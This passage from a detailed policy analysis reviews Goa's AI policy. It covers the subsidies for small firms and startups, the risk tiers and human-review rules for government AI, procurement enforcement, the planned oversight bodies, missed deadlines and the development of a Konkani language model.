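A guesthouse that spends ₹4 lakh on a system to forecast bookings would get ₹1 lakh from the state. The subsidy reaches its ₹10 lakh cap at ₹40 lakh of spending, so a food processor with a ₹60 lakh project would get back about 17% of its cost. The subsidy would cost the state ₹20 crore a year if all 200 firms reached the cap, or ₹2 crore if all their projects were the size of the guesthouse's.

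The true figure would probably be nearer the lower end, because few Goan firms could put ₹40 lakh into one project. The Government of Goa's *Overview on MSMEs in Goa* counts 91,034 registered MSMEs in May 2026, and 98.3% of them are micro enterprises. Only 1,528 firms in the state are small or medium-sized. A micro enterprise can have sales of up to ₹10 crore a year under the Union's definition, but most are far smaller. The draft reserves no places for micro enterprises, so the larger firms, which have accountants to write the plans, could easily take most of the money.

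The subsidy also fits poorly with how firms buy AI. A shop or hotel typically rents software by the month and spends staff time learning to use it, and neither is a capital cost in the usual sense. Read strictly, the draft would help a factory buy cameras to inspect its products but give nothing to a travel agent who pays for a chatbot subscription. The guidelines could fix this by counting the first year's subscription and training as project costs.

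The draft also allows a conflict of interest, because the company that carries out the free diagnosis can sell the system it recommends. In a state this small, advisers and suppliers will often be the same people. A simple rule that nobody may sell to a firm they have assessed would be somewhat inconvenient, but without it the free workshop could become a publicly funded sales visit.

### What is left of the programme

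By October the programme looked different. Business Standard lists mentoring and guidance on India's data protection law alongside the free assessments and subsidised advice for up to 600 firms, but does not mention a capital subsidy. The total matches the draft's 200 firms a year for three years.

It is unclear whether the subsidy survived, because "subsidised advisory services" might be a loose description of the second stage. Still, business owners would most want to know about a grant of up to ₹10 lakh, so its absence is some evidence that the government dropped it. Cost would be a plausible reason, since 600 subsidies at the cap come to ₹60 crore, almost a quarter of the policy's ₹250 crore. Until the guidelines appear, a firm would be unwise to buy equipment expecting to get a quarter of the price back.

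The guidance on data protection is new and more urgent than the rest, because firms have until May 2027 to meet the main duties under the DPDP Act. Even a small guesthouse holds copies of guests' identity documents. If the programme starts in April 2027, after the state election, the guidance will reach most firms too late to help them prepare.

Goa already advises and supports small firms through Business Facilitation Centres, set up under a national programme called RAMP. According to the state's official dashboard, experts at these and related centres have helped 2,762 MSMEs. With some extra training, these experts could take on the AI assessments, which would be quicker than building a separate network. Their record-keeping needs work first, though, because the dashboard shows two completed training batches but 10,086 people trained, which seem inconsistent.

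There has also been a small trial run. The Goan's *Goa-IDC hosts AI workshop for SMEs* (2025) reports that the state's industrial development corporation and the World Economic Forum brought 30 firms together in April 2025 to discuss their readiness for AI and launched a guidebook for them. Twenty such workshops would reach all 600 firms, so that target is easy to meet, but it is much harder to make sure that firms change something afterwards.

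### Evidence on advice and subsidies

The best recent evidence for the diagnosis stage comes from an experiment with 515 high-growth startups, described in Kim, Kim and Koning's *Mapping AI into Production* (2026). A randomly chosen group was shown how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. Those startups found 44% more uses for AI than the rest and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. This suggests that many firms have access to useful tools but don't know where to apply them, which is the problem Goa's free workshop is meant to solve. But the companies that were already doing best gained the most, and the results may not apply to very different businesses, such as a family hardware shop in Margao.

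*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis et al., 2024) reports less encouraging results from Kenya, where the businesses studied were closer to Goa's micro enterprises. Some of the 640 small business owners in the experiment got an AI adviser on WhatsApp, and the others got a standard business guide. On average, the adviser made no difference to sales or profits. Owners whose businesses had been doing well before the trial gained about 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. The weaker businesses seem to have asked for help with harder problems, where general advice was of little use or misled them. The trial's model is now several generations old, so a current one might do better. The case for a human mentor who knows the business still seems strong, particularly for the weakest firms.

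Advice seems to work better when somebody stays to help carry it out. Bloom and colleagues tested this in textile plants near Mumbai in *Does Management Matter?* (2013). Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems in every plant, then four more months helping managers carry out the recommendations in a randomly chosen group. Productivity in that group rose by 17% in the first year compared with the plants that got only the diagnosis. These firms had a few hundred workers each and received consulting worth far more than Goa could afford to give 600 businesses, but Goa faces almost the same choice if it has replaced the second stage with lighter support. The state might get more from helping 200 firms carry out the advice than from assessing 600.

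*AI Adoption, Productivity and Employment* (Aldasoro et al., 2026) studied more than 12,000 European firms and estimated that adopting AI raises output per worker by about 4%. The gains were greater where firms also invested in training and data. They were concentrated in medium-sized and large firms, and Goa has only 146 medium-sized enterprises.

The evidence on subsidies for buying AI is much thinner. The closest comparison is Help to Grow: Digital, a British government programme for ordinary business software. It launched in 2022 and paid half the price of approved products, up to £5,000. It aimed to reach 100,000 firms, but so few applied that the government closed it early, in February 2023. The discount was twice as generous as Goa's, so price was probably not what held most firms back. They still had to choose a product, move their records across and retrain their staff. This counts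 in favour of Goa's decision to put the diagnosis first, and makes the possible loss of the capital subsidy less worrying.

Goa could test at little expense whether the support raises firms' sales. If more than 600 firms apply, the state could choose among equally suitable applicants by lottery and then compare the sales of those accepted and those turned away. Its tax department already has the figures for firms large enough to file goods and services tax (GST) returns. Under the draft, firms report only whether they deployed a system, so a hotel could report a forecasting tool that its staff never use.

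### The offer to startups and larger companies

Both the draft and the October version include fast-track registration for AI companies. The draft would provide it through "single-window clearance", in which a company makes one application instead of approaching each department separately, with a multilingual chatbot to guide it. The draft sets no deadline in days for registration.

The other terms for startups come from the draft. AI startups would get subsidised office space for their first three years, and the state would open the Goa AI Lab, a shared workspace, in an unfinished state IT park. A seed fund would invest in AI startups led by women. Researchers who file patents on AI for tourism, farming or fisheries could apply for grants to bring their inventions to market. The draft gives no amount for any of these. It sets the annual hackathon's prize pool at ₹10 lakh, which is small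 but probably enough to attract students.

Government pilots could help a startup more than any of the grants, because a young company that can name a government department as a customer finds it much easier to win the next customer. Each year a department would publish a real problem, and startups would compete to solve it at the hackathon. The best would go on to a paid pilot, with a faster purchasing route to full adoption if it worked. The state would also set aside some low-risk pilots for startups and publish the results. Moving from a pilot to full adoption is the difficult step, because a pilot might cost a few lakh and a statewide system several crore. If the department gives the startup the larger contract without a fresh tender, it needs the Finance Department's consent above ₹20 lakh. If it holds a tender, a bigger company could win with a cheaper copy of the startup's idea.

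For large companies, the main attraction is the seven-year refund of state GST for research centres with at least 50 Goan employees. Its value depends on where the customers are. Software services usually carry GST at 18%, and half of that goes to the state on a sale within Goa. A centre that billed ₹10 crore to Goan customers would pay the state up to ₹90 lakh, less credits for tax on its own purchases. But a research centre normally works for its parent company. If the parent is in Bengaluru, the centre charges a different tax that applies to sales between states, while work for a parent in California counts as an export and normally carries no GST. Unless the guidelines define the refund more broadly, it is worth least to the global research laboratories it is supposed to attract.

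The draft doesn't define a Goan employee either. The natural definition to borrow would be the one in the state's startup policy, which covers anyone born in Goa, anyone domiciled there for at least ten years, and the spouse of either if they registered the marriage in Goa.

The target is for five global AI companies to "establish presence" in Goa by 2028. If that means a registered office and a few staff, the state can probably meet it, since Goa is an attractive place for executives to visit. Five research centres employing 50 Goans each would be a much bigger achievement. Anthropic chose Bengaluru for its first Indian office, and OpenAI chose New Delhi. Goa's tax refund can't match the advantage of being close to engineers in Bengaluru or to the Union government in New Delhi.

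### The Goa Startup Policy 2025

AI startups can already get help under Goa's existing startup policy, without waiting for the AI policy. The cabinet approved the startup policy on 10 August 2025 and the government rolled it out in October, according to *Goa State MSME Policy 2026* (2026), published by the accountants' institute ICAI. It replaced a policy from 2021.

The Government of Goa's *Goa Startup Policy 2025* (2025) defines a startup as a company or partnership up to ten years old, with sales of no more than ₹100 crore a year, that is working on something new or can grow quickly. It lists AI among the fields that qualify. The state wants 1,000 startups employing 10,000 Goans by 2028, with 100 of them backed by venture capital and 50 working with the government. Many benefits go only to a "local start-up", in which Goans have held at least half the shares since it was founded.

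The four startup schemes that The Navhind Times described as new in November 2026 were already in the policy, which names all twelve of its schemes. The Goan also listed them when it reported the policy's notification. In November, the state probably issued the detailed rules or began taking applications.

One of the four, the Campus Innovation Scheme, reimburses students for the cost of developing a project, as Government of Goa's *Goa Government paves the way for startup success with game-changing policy* (2025) explains. The published rules of the other three set these limits:

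| Scheme | Most that one startup can get | Startups a year | Highest yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women Entrepreneur Vitality | ₹2.4 lakh (₹20,000 a month) | 50 | ₹1.2 crore |
| Promotion and Marketing Assistance | ₹75,000 | 40 | ₹30 lakh |
| Skill Enhancement | ₹1 lakh, once | 30 | ₹30 lakh |

Together they could cost ₹1.8 crore a year, more than the ₹1.3 crore that follows from The Navhind Times' figures for all four. The newspaper gave the smallest benefit as ₹20,000 a year, but may have mistaken a monthly payment for a yearly one.

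The women's scheme is the most generous of the three and has the most restrictive rules. Under the Government of Goa's *Women Entrepreneur Vitality Scheme*, the founder must be 30 or younger and have no other income, and her company must be less than a year old and have a place in a recognised Goan incubator. The scheme calls the money a monthly stipend, but it only reimburses her for spending after she sends in receipts. The state then has 60 days to decide and "ideally" another 60 to pay. A woman with no other income could therefore wait four months to be reimbursed, which favours founders whose families can support them.

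A founder also can't have received a similar grant from any other government body. This rule could conflict with the AI policy's seed fund for women, because a founder who accepts money from one programme might become ineligible for the other. Both programmes are in the same department, so it should be easy to settle whether she can combine them.

The rules for training have a similar flaw. Government of Goa's *Skill Enhancement Scheme* refunds half the cost of courses in AI and other new technologies, but only at institutions recognised by an official body such as the University Grants Commission, and only for employees who have been with the startup for a year. This excludes most of the short online courses that programmers take to keep up with AI, and anyone hired within the past year. Government of Goa's *Promotion and Marketing Assistance Scheme*, which helps startups attend trade fairs,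 is simpler. It refunds up to half the cost of a stall and travel for one event a year, and an outsider's company can qualify after operating in Goa for 12 months.

The Government of Goa's *Seed Capital Grant*, another of the twelve schemes, offers a larger sum. It gives up to ₹10 lakh each to 100 startups a year, so it could cost ₹10 crore annually, several times as much as the three schemes in the table. The Goan reports that founders present their ideas to a committee, which considers whether the business is feasible and how it would earn money. This grant is likely to be more useful to a new AI company than any measure for which the AI draft gives a figure.

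The startup policy also has a lease subsidy and a scheme for patent costs, which both overlap with offers in the AI draft. The AI policy mainly adds a path into government contracts for startups. Running the rest through the existing schemes, with extra money for AI companies, would be simpler than setting up a second office subsidy with its own forms.

### Whether Goa is too small

The obvious objection is that Goa is too small to sustain a startup economy. It has few local customers, investors and engineers, and Mumbai is a short flight away. Business Standard's *Unicorns on the beach* (2026) accepts that Goa is unlikely to rival Bengaluru, Mumbai or Gurgaon soon in the number of startups or the depth of its venture capital networks.

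The government and some founders reply that Goa's small size is an advantage. Kartikeya Tiwari, who moved his business from Delhi and co-founded the property app GoBro, told the newspaper, "What works for Goa is its smallness, its very piloting nature". Distances are short, and a company can test a product on a manageable number of people and get a quick response. Officials add that most Goans speak English and that founders like living in the state. According to The Goan, Khaunte cites as successes Molbio Diagnostics, which makes portable testing equipment, and Spintly, which makes wireless access systems for buildings.

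The figures partly support the government. Goa had 132 startups in 2020 and 846 in September 2026, according to government data reported by Business Standard. Based on the startup policy's slightly older figures, Goa had about 41 recognised startups per 100,000 people, compared with about 10 nationally. Part of Goa's growth reflects a national trend, since India's total also rose about fivefold between 2020 and 2025. But 100 to 150 startups moved to Goa from Delhi, Mumbai and Bengaluru in the last two years, so the state is attracting some founders who had a choice of location. Goa needs only 154 more startups to reach its target of 1,000 by 2028.

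The number of startups is a weak measure of an economy. A company needs to complete some paperwork to get Union government recognition, but it doesn't need customers or staff. When the state published its startup policy, 651 Goan startups had Union recognition and only 279 had the state's own certificate. A company can also move its address to Goa without moving its employees. Radhika Ghai, who advises the state's startup division, does her planning in Goa and brings her team there four or five times a year, but her company is based in Delhi.

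The two success stories are also weaker evidence for government policy than the minister suggests. Molbio was founded in 2000, long before Goa had any startup policy. Spintly has raised $10 million and sells to national companies such as Godrej and Tata Consumer Products, which is good evidence that a Goan company can overcome a small home market by finding customers elsewhere. Tiwari likewise plans to take GoBro to Pune and Mumbai. Goa works as a place to start and test a product, particularly one for hotels, but a company that succeeds will soon need customers, and probably staff, in bigger cities.

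The shortage of skilled workers is therefore a more serious limit than the shortage of customers. For the state to meet its 2028 targets, its 1,000 startups would have to employ an average of ten Goans each, and an AI company can't fill those jobs with people who hold a four-hour certificate. The government seems to recognise the problem, because it plans to map Goans' skills and match them with what founders need. That survey would be worth finishing before the state promises tax refunds for research centres with 50 Goan employees, since it would show whether there are enough qualified Goans to staff even one.

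## Rules for the government's own use of AI

Goa's government would be one of the state's main users of AI, and it has far more power over its own departments than over private firms. Its April draft sorts the departments' AI systems into four tiers by risk. High-risk systems would have to meet four conditions before use, and the state would enforce the rules mainly through its purchasing contracts.

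The approved text doesn't seem to be public, so the rules below come from the draft, and it is unclear how many of them the cabinet adopted. Business Standard's account of the October version doesn't mention risk tiers, but it is a short article about money and training and could easily have left them out.

### What departments would use AI for

Many of the planned uses are administrative. AI would sort public complaints and send them to the right department, help officials answer requests under India's Right to Information Act, and check building plans. The GoaOnline portal would have a chatbot, and investors would have another to track their applications. Hospitals would use AI to help with diagnosis and manage stocks of medicine. Village health centres would use it in remote consultations to decide which patients need care first, and schools would use it to try to predict which pupils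 will drop out.

Other uses involve monitoring places and people. Cameras would help manage traffic at congested junctions. On busy beaches, they would scan for swimmers in trouble, rip currents, unattended luggage and public disorder, and alert lifeguards or the emergency services. Satellites would monitor mining in the Western Ghats, the mountains on Goa's eastern side, and a dashboard would track each mining lease's compliance with environmental rules. Mining is a good candidate for AI because inspectors can't be at every pit and Goa has a history of illegal extraction, which led India's Supreme Court to halt the state's iron ore mining in 2012.

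The most unusual proposal is software that scans residents' reviews and local reports for early signs that people are tired of tourists. The state would publish the results every quarter. This could be a cheap way to notice a problem early, provided the software measures opinion across a village and doesn't keep files on the people who complain.

The government may start using AI in some services before the rules are in place. According to a Marathi-language report by Pudhari News, Goa Medical College, the state's main public hospital, will soon offer AI-based treatment services.

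### Four tiers of risk

Each department would classify every AI system that it buys, builds or uses. It would follow a Risk Classification Schedule, a list of particular uses and their tiers, which a new Goa AI Authority would publish. Until then, departments have only the draft's definitions and examples:

| Tier | What belongs in it | Examples in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Uses that Goa will not buy, run or allow in public functions under its control | Social scoring of citizens; untargeted mass collection of biometric data; routine emotion recognition in schools or workplaces; intimate images made without consent; undisclosed impersonation of officials |
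| High | Systems that materially influence decisions about citizens' rights, entitlements, health, safety or legal standing | Triage and diagnosis in public hospitals; student assessment; scoring for benefits; mining surveillance that triggers enforcement; police tools; public-facing generative AI that can produce synthetic media |
| Medium | Systems that improve operations but could affect safety or rights | Tourist crowd management; traffic routing that affects emergency services; checks on building plans |
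| Low | Internal productivity and analysis with no direct effect on citizens | None |

A department must meet four conditions before it puts a high-risk system into service. It needs an approved AI impact assessment, which is a written review of the risks and how the department will reduce them. It needs a plan for human oversight. It must give the IT department documents describing the model and its data. The system's security and record-keeping must meet a "State AI Assurance Standard".

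These requirements are reasonable for triage software, for example. The assessment should consider what happens if the program underrates a heart attack, and the data documents should show whether its developers trained it on patients like Goa's. If a patient dies, the logs would let investigators see what the program recommended and what the nurse did next.

The medium tier is much weaker because the draft attaches no conditions to it. Departments classify their own systems, and choosing medium risk over high risk generally spares them four sets of paperwork, so they have a reason to choose the lower tier. This could easily happen with checks on building plans. The draft puts them in the medium tier, but refusing permission to build affects the owner's rights, which is part of the definition of high risk. The tier should depend on whether the software only points out a missing drawing or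 recommends a refusal.

The draft could class the GoaOnline chatbot as high-risk. It treats public-facing generative systems as high-risk if they can produce synthetic media, and its definition of deepfakes includes text that misrepresents a real person or event. Almost any modern chatbot can write such text if a user asks. Read literally, the draft would require a chatbot that explains how to renew a licence to get the same approvals as a hospital triage system. That seems excessive, although the approvals would make sense for a chatbot that tells people whether they qualify for a pension.

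### One beach camera in three tiers

Suppose the tourism department installs cameras at Baga, a crowded beach in north Goa, to count visitors and warn when there are too many. Crowd management is medium-risk, so the decision would fall to the department's AI nodal officer, a senior official each department must appoint to coordinate its use of AI. The draft generally treats the medium tier lightly, but it requires a human oversight plan for any surveillance of beaches and tourist sites. If the system costs more than ₹10 lakh, the department must also write a Technical Assessment Memorandum, though the draft doesn't specify what goes in it. From 2027, the nodal officer would probably also have to approve an "AI Readiness Declaration", which the draft requires before the state buys any new digital government system.

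The police then ask the supplier to turn on face matching, so that the cameras alert them when somebody on a list of suspects walks past. The system is now a law-enforcement tool and therefore high-risk, even though the cameras are the same. The police would need to meet all four conditions. They would also need a lawful basis and documented safeguards, which the draft requires for any police use of AI.

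Establishing a lawful basis could be the hardest part. In *K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India* (2017), the Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right and held that the state needs a law, a legitimate aim and proportionate means to intrude on it. A cabinet policy is not a law, so the police would need authority from a statute, and a court might not accept that general policing powers cover scanning everyone on a beach.

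If the supplier also stores every visitor's face in a searchable database, the system is prohibited, regardless of any assessment or oversight plan.

Live face matching blurs the line between high-risk and prohibited uses, because a camera has to scan every face to find one suspect. The draft's main text promises prohibitions on mass surveillance, but an annex on Gujarat's police cameras describes the prohibition as covering mass surveillance "without lawful basis, proportionality, and documented human oversight". This implies that mass surveillance is allowed if the police have all three, and a police force that wants face matching would cite the annex. The Risk Classification Schedule should settle the question, for example by limiting live matching to people wanted for serious crimes and requiring the police to delete everyone else's data immediately.

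The draft also lacks a rule for systems that change. A supplier can add face matching through a software update after the tourism department has classified the cameras as medium-risk. Departments should have to reclassify a system whenever they add a function or give another body access to it.

### Human review of decisions

Under the draft, AI may not be the sole basis for any adverse administrative decision. An official must review the case, and the person affected must get an explanation. Similarly, diagnostic software may assist doctors but not act alone, and an official must confirm a suspected mining violation before the state takes enforcement action.

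Mining is an easy case for human review. If a satellite image suggests that a company has dug outside its lease, the department can send a surveyor to inspect the site. A score that combines records from several databases is much harder to check, and the official who receives it may have no independent evidence.

Telangana's Samagra Vedika system links government records to find people who don't qualify for benefits. Al Jazeera reported in 2024 that it had wrongly deprived thousands of poor families of subsidised food. One family in Hyderabad lost its ration card because the system confused the husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner who had a similar name. Officials were supposed to verify the results, but applicants said officials trusted the database over the person in front of them. A rule against using AI as the "sole basis" for a decision would have done little for that family,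 since an official was already involved.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) suggests that this is a general weakness. Green examined 41 such policies and concluded from research on human judgement that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. They often accept an algorithm's bad recommendations and sometimes override good ones. Green recommends that agencies be required to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show that any proposed oversight works, before they adopt the algorithm.

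Goa's human oversight plans could take this into account, but the draft doesn't define what a plan must contain. At a minimum, the reviewing official needs enough time, access to the underlying records and the authority to disagree. The department should also count how often officials reject the software's recommendations. If they reject only one in a thousand, the software may be very accurate, or officials may not be checking its output. The department could find out which by adding deliberate errors to a sample of cases and counting how many the officials catch.

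The right to an explanation may protect people better than the review does. A rickshaw puller who learns he lost his rations because he "owns a car" can prove that he doesn't. But the draft guarantees an explanation only after an adverse decision. If software puts a patient or a complaint at the back of a queue, the department may not consider that a decision, and so may not explain it.

### Enforcement through contracts

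The draft would enforce its AI rules mainly through Infotech Corporation of Goa (ITG), the state's existing technology purchasing agency. ITG's managing director attended a meeting on the policy in March, according to Goa Plus News' *DITEC initiates stakeholder meet to deliberate on formulation of AI Policy* (2026). ITG would put the rules into every tender and into the terms for becoming an approved supplier. Suppliers would have to accept the risk classification and impact assessment, document their models, allow audits and report incidents. If a supplier broke these terms, the state could withhold payment, end the contract or bar the supplier from future work.

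Withholding payment is likely to be the most useful penalty. Ending a contract can hurt the state as much as the supplier, particularly if a hospital depends on the software. Debarring a supplier is slower because Indian courts require the government to give the company a hearing first.

High-risk systems would also have an outside audit every year, and another after an incident if necessary. To spare suppliers duplicate work, the state would accept audits based on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. That saves money, but a certificate doesn't show that a particular product is accurate. A company with good procedures could pass and still sell triage software that performs badly on elderly Goans. The draft separately calls for results broken down by group, and auditors should have to check those figures for every system that affects health or benefits.

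The draft penalizes only suppliers, although many of the duties belong to departments. If a hospital starts using a program without an approved assessment, the company that delivered it on time may have done nothing wrong, so withholding its payment would be unfair. The official who skipped the assessment would face no penalty under the draft. The IT department would publish yearly compliance figures, which might embarrass a department into doing better. The Finance Department could provide a stronger check by refusing to fund any high-risk system without an approved assessment.

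Contracts also don't cover AI that the state gets without a tender. A clerk can paste a citizen's complaint into a free chatbot, and a department's own programmers can build a tool from an open model. The tiers still apply to both, but ITG would never see either one. Small purchases are another gap, because a department could avoid the technical memorandum by buying software that costs ₹12 lakh a year six months at a time.

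Two of the purchasing conditions need correction. The draft calls for a procurement framework that monitors compliance with "the GDPR and AI Act", the European Union's data protection and AI laws. These don't normally govern a Goan department's dealings with Goan residents, and the draft elsewhere correctly treats India's DPDP Act as the legal minimum. The reference may come from borrowed text. If it reached the tender templates, a small company in Panaji might have to pay for advice on European law before it could sell complaint-sorting software to the state government. The draft also requires suppliers to disclose the energy use and carbon emissions of each use of their model. Few AI companies publish such figures for every model, so a strict reading could exclude some of the best products, while a loose one would encourage suppliers to submit guesses.

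### The bodies in charge

The Goa AI Advisory Council would be at the top, chaired by the Chief Minister or another minister. The draft gives it 23 seats and requires it to meet at least once a quarter. Six seats go to the top civil servants for finance, education, health, agriculture, fisheries and tourism, and others to the heads of Goa University, IIT Goa and NIT Goa. Industry associations have three seats and startups two. Another two members must include at least one woman and one representative of a marginalised community.

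The council could give the policy political weight, but its membership suits promotion better than oversight. It has no seat for the home department, which is responsible for the police, or for the mines department, although both would use high-risk systems. It also has no seat reserved for a lawyer or a patients' group. The five industry members could come from companies that want government contracts, and the draft does not require them to leave when the council discusses those contracts.

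A version of the council may already exist. NDTV quotes the IT department's director, Kabir Shirgaonkar, as saying the government formed it before drafting the policy. It is unclear whether that council has the same members as the one in the draft.

The state chief data officer would be a senior civil servant, of at least joint secretary rank, responsible for the quality and sharing of government data and for compliance with the DPDP Act. It is unclear whether Goa has appointed anyone. The appointment should come early in the programme, because most impact assessments will depend on knowing what data the state holds and where it came from.

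The departmental nodal officers would do most of the daily work. Each would send the IT department a yearly plan for adopting AI and make sure their own department follows the policy. These duties conflict, because an officer whose plan promises three new AI systems this year has little reason to declare one high-risk and delay it. The state could reduce the conflict by having an officer from another department review each classification, which would cost almost nothing in a government this small.

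The draft would also create a non-profit company under Section 8 of the Companies Act 2013. The company would run the Goa AI Lab, the hackathon, an AI summit and international partnerships, and manage the startup pilots in government. A company can usually hire and sign contracts faster than a government department. The draft gives the company no regulatory role, which is sensible because it would be promoting many of the systems that need checking. It doesn't appear to have started work.

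The draft gives the Goa AI Authority the central regulatory role, but its chapter on institutions doesn't describe the Authority. The Authority would publish the Risk Classification Schedule and the procurement framework, and keep a register of impact assessments for systems that can make deepfakes. The draft provides for an executive order to create it and a budget line to pay its staff, but doesn't specify who would lead it, who would appoint them, or whether it could stop a department from using a system. Maharashtra, by comparison, announced three AI committees in October with separate responsibility for strategy, incentives and technical review, according to Free Press Journal's *Maharashtra Sets Up 3 Panels To Monitor AI Projects* (2026).

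The missing description matters most for impact assessments. Somebody has to approve them, but the draft doesn't name anyone. If the nodal officer approves them, each department would judge its own work. The IT department has more expertise, but it runs many of the state's AI projects. The Authority is the natural choice if it can refuse approval and has members from outside the IT department, including a doctor, a lawyer and a security specialist. Five or six members would probably be enough for Goa.

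### Deadlines and missing pieces

The draft sets these dates for the rules on government AI:

| Measure | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Impact assessments in operation | September 2026 |
| Goa AI Authority and Risk Classification Schedule | December 2026 |
| AI Ethics Framework | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Every government AI system classified | December 2027 |
| Panel of outside auditors | Between April 2027 and March 2028 |
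| Procurement toolkit with model tender clauses | 2027 in three places, 2029 in another |

The government unveiled the final policy on 22 October, after the first deadline had passed. The IT department could have started assessments on its own authority, but it doesn't seem to have published a form or instructions for them. The approved policy must either contain a later date or set a deadline that was impossible to meet.

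The December deadline is also unrealistic. In the draft, the state promises to consult the public for 45 to 60 days before it finalises the Risk Classification Schedule. That is three or four times as long as the public had to comment on the policy itself. A consultation that began in the first week of December would end in mid-January at the earliest. Missing the deadline would be better than shortening the consultation, because the schedule will determine which systems get serious checks.

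The intended date for the procurement toolkit is almost certainly 2027, because the toolkit is supposed to include a design checklist that departments need by then. If ITG took 2029 as its deadline, departments could buy AI without standard contract terms for most of the policy's three years, and the state could find it hard to add audit rights to contracts it had already signed. The timetable also mistakenly starts the second phase in January 2026, three months before the first, so nobody seems to have checked the dates against each other. Khaunte called the draft "both practical and ambitious" at its release, according to PSU Watch.

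The draft also leaves a gap for systems already in use. The four conditions apply when a department puts a high-risk system into service, so one already running may need only a classification by December 2027. One of the draft's indicators is the percentage of high-risk systems with a completed assessment. That figure would always be 100% if every system needed an assessment before use, so the drafters probably expected some to operate without one. The approved policy should set a date by which older systems must pass an assessment or shut down.

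The draft claims to cover systems run from outside Goa. This is reasonable for systems the state buys, because a contract can bind the supplier of a hospital's software whether the server is in Mumbai or Virginia. If a system processes personal data abroad, the department using it must tell the IT department beforehand and document the risks. The draft also claims to cover other remote systems with "substantial effects" in Goa, but it doesn't define that phrase, and the state would have no contract to enforce.

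The assurance standard could cause the most immediate trouble. The draft mentions it once, as the fourth condition for high-risk systems, and doesn't say what it will contain, who will write it or when. Under a strict reading, no department could start using a high-risk system until the state had written the standard. If Goa Medical College's new services include AI diagnosis, the hospital would have to wait or ignore the rule. Waiting could also keep patients from benefiting now from a good program, such as one that spots tuberculosis on X-rays.

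It is unclear whether the approved policy fixed any of these problems other than the September date. The state could address some of them by borrowing existing rules and forms. India's national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, requires organisations to keep system logs for 180 days and report serious incidents within six hours, and Goa could use these requirements as a temporary security standard. Canada has published the questionnaire that its federal departments use for impact assessments, which Goa could adapt in a few weeks. If the state adopted both and issued a short order naming who approves the assessments, the hospital could begin its checks without waiting for the full toolkit.

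## The Konkani language model, public data and computing power

Many of the services Goa plans need software that works in Konkani. Under the Government of Goa's April draft, farmers would get advice in Konkani on cashew, paddy and coconut, government schools would use the language for adaptive lessons, and a tourist app would offer it alongside five other languages. The draft therefore includes a Konkani language model, a store of government data for developers, and about 100 graphics processors (GPUs) to train and run AI. The model is furthest along, with a first version released in October 2026.

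### Why Konkani is hard for AI

India's 2011 census counted about 2.26 million Konkani speakers, fewer than half of them in Goa. Marathi, a close relative, has more than 80 million. How well an AI model learns a language depends mainly on how much text in that language it is trained on, so a model trained on a little Konkani and a great deal of Marathi tends to mix the two.

Konkani is also written in several scripts. Goa's official language law of 1987 recognises it in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi (Naik, 2026, *Konkani's unfinished journey*). Many Goan Catholics write it in Roman letters, known as Romi, and many speakers in Karnataka use the Kannada script. A computer stores the same word in three scripts as three unrelated strings of characters, so what a model learns from a Romi newspaper may not help it read a Devanagari one.

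Using software to convert all text into one script only partly solves the problem. In *Konkani LLM*, Fernandes and Patkar (2026), working at Don Bosco College of Engineering in Goa, used automatic conversion to fill out their training data. Their models wrote badly formed sentences, partly because the conversion introduced phonetic errors that clashed with the dialects. The dialects differ between north and south Goa and along the coast to Mangaluru, and these differences matter even more for speech.

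There is little public Konkani data to train a language model on. Government answers in the Parliament of India list three Konkani datasets from the Central Institute of Indian Languages: a body of text, speech recordings, and recordings matched to sentences. The Union's data platform, AIKosh, also has transcripts of radio news from Panaji, but the whole collection is only 7.58 MB. One file is about 94 KB, so if that is typical, there are around 80 bulletins. At 1,000 words each, they would total about 80,000 words, the length of one novel. By comparison, Meta trained Llama 3.1, a widely used open model, on about 15 trillion word fragments.

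### From an agreement to a model

Goa's partner is BHASHINI, a Union government programme that provides translation and speech tools for Indian languages. The state signed an agreement with it in August 2025, according to the Government of Goa's *Goa AI Mission 2027 Sets Roadmap for Citizen-First Digital Transformation* (2025). The draft also lists Goa University and the Thomas Stephens Konknni Kendr, a Jesuit research institute, as collaborators and includes a promise to release the model as open-source infrastructure. The institute has long worked with Romi, so its involvement could help the project serve Romi readers as well as Devanagari readers.

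On 17 July 2026 the state and BHASHINI held a workshop in Panaji. The Goan's *Goa launches BHASHINI workshop to boost Konkani AI, voice-based citizen services* (2026) reports that Khaunte described the goal as a conversational model, with translation tools for government departments. He gave the example of the official gazette, where departments upload notifications in English, and wants farmers to be able to get the same information in Konkani. The workshop also trained officials to use the tools. IANS's *MeitY partners Goa to advance language-first digital public infrastructure* (2026) reports that BHASHINI demonstrated translation, speech recognition and synthetic speech, and that a separate session on Konkani covered how to expand the datasets, improve the models and choose uses for them.

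Three months later, BHASHINI launched a Konkani model for text and speech at the Goa AI Tech Conclave (The Navhind Times, *Konkani language model launched at Goa AI Tech Conclave*, 2026). Around the start of December, the state began a pilot drive called Data Daan, or "data donation". Through the drive, the state asks Konkani speakers, language experts and cultural organisations to contribute material and check each other's contributions (Patnaik, *State launches ‘Data Daan’ drive to refine Konkani AI model*, 2026).

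Launching a model in October and asking for data in December is workable, because people can try a first version, see where it fails and supply what is missing. This order suggests that the October model is an early one. BHASHINI's national donation drive already asks volunteers to read sentences aloud, transcribe recordings and translate short texts, and Konkani would need all three. Other volunteers then check the contributions, engineers train the model on the ones that pass, and testers try it on material it has not seen. A department should connect the model to a public service only after these steps. The draft schedules that connection for April 2027 to March 2028, which leaves time for proper testing.

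The drive should record each contributor's dialect and script, because volunteers are likely to be educated people who write Devanagari comfortably. A model trained mostly on their data could score well on average and still misunderstand a fisherman from Salcete. The collectors also need clear consent for recordings, since a voice can identify the speaker even without a name.

Konkani also lacks standard terms for much of what governments write about. A July press note from the Government of Goa (2026) describes work with a Union commission to expand the language's scientific and technical vocabulary for academic and administrative use. This would directly help the gazette project. If three departments use three words for "mutation" (the transfer of a land title in the official record), a translation system will probably use all three.

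It is unclear how well BHASHINI's model performs, which existing model it builds on, if any, and whether outsiders can download it. The state should publish test results for each script and for speech before it puts the model into the GoaOnline chatbot.

### How well other models do

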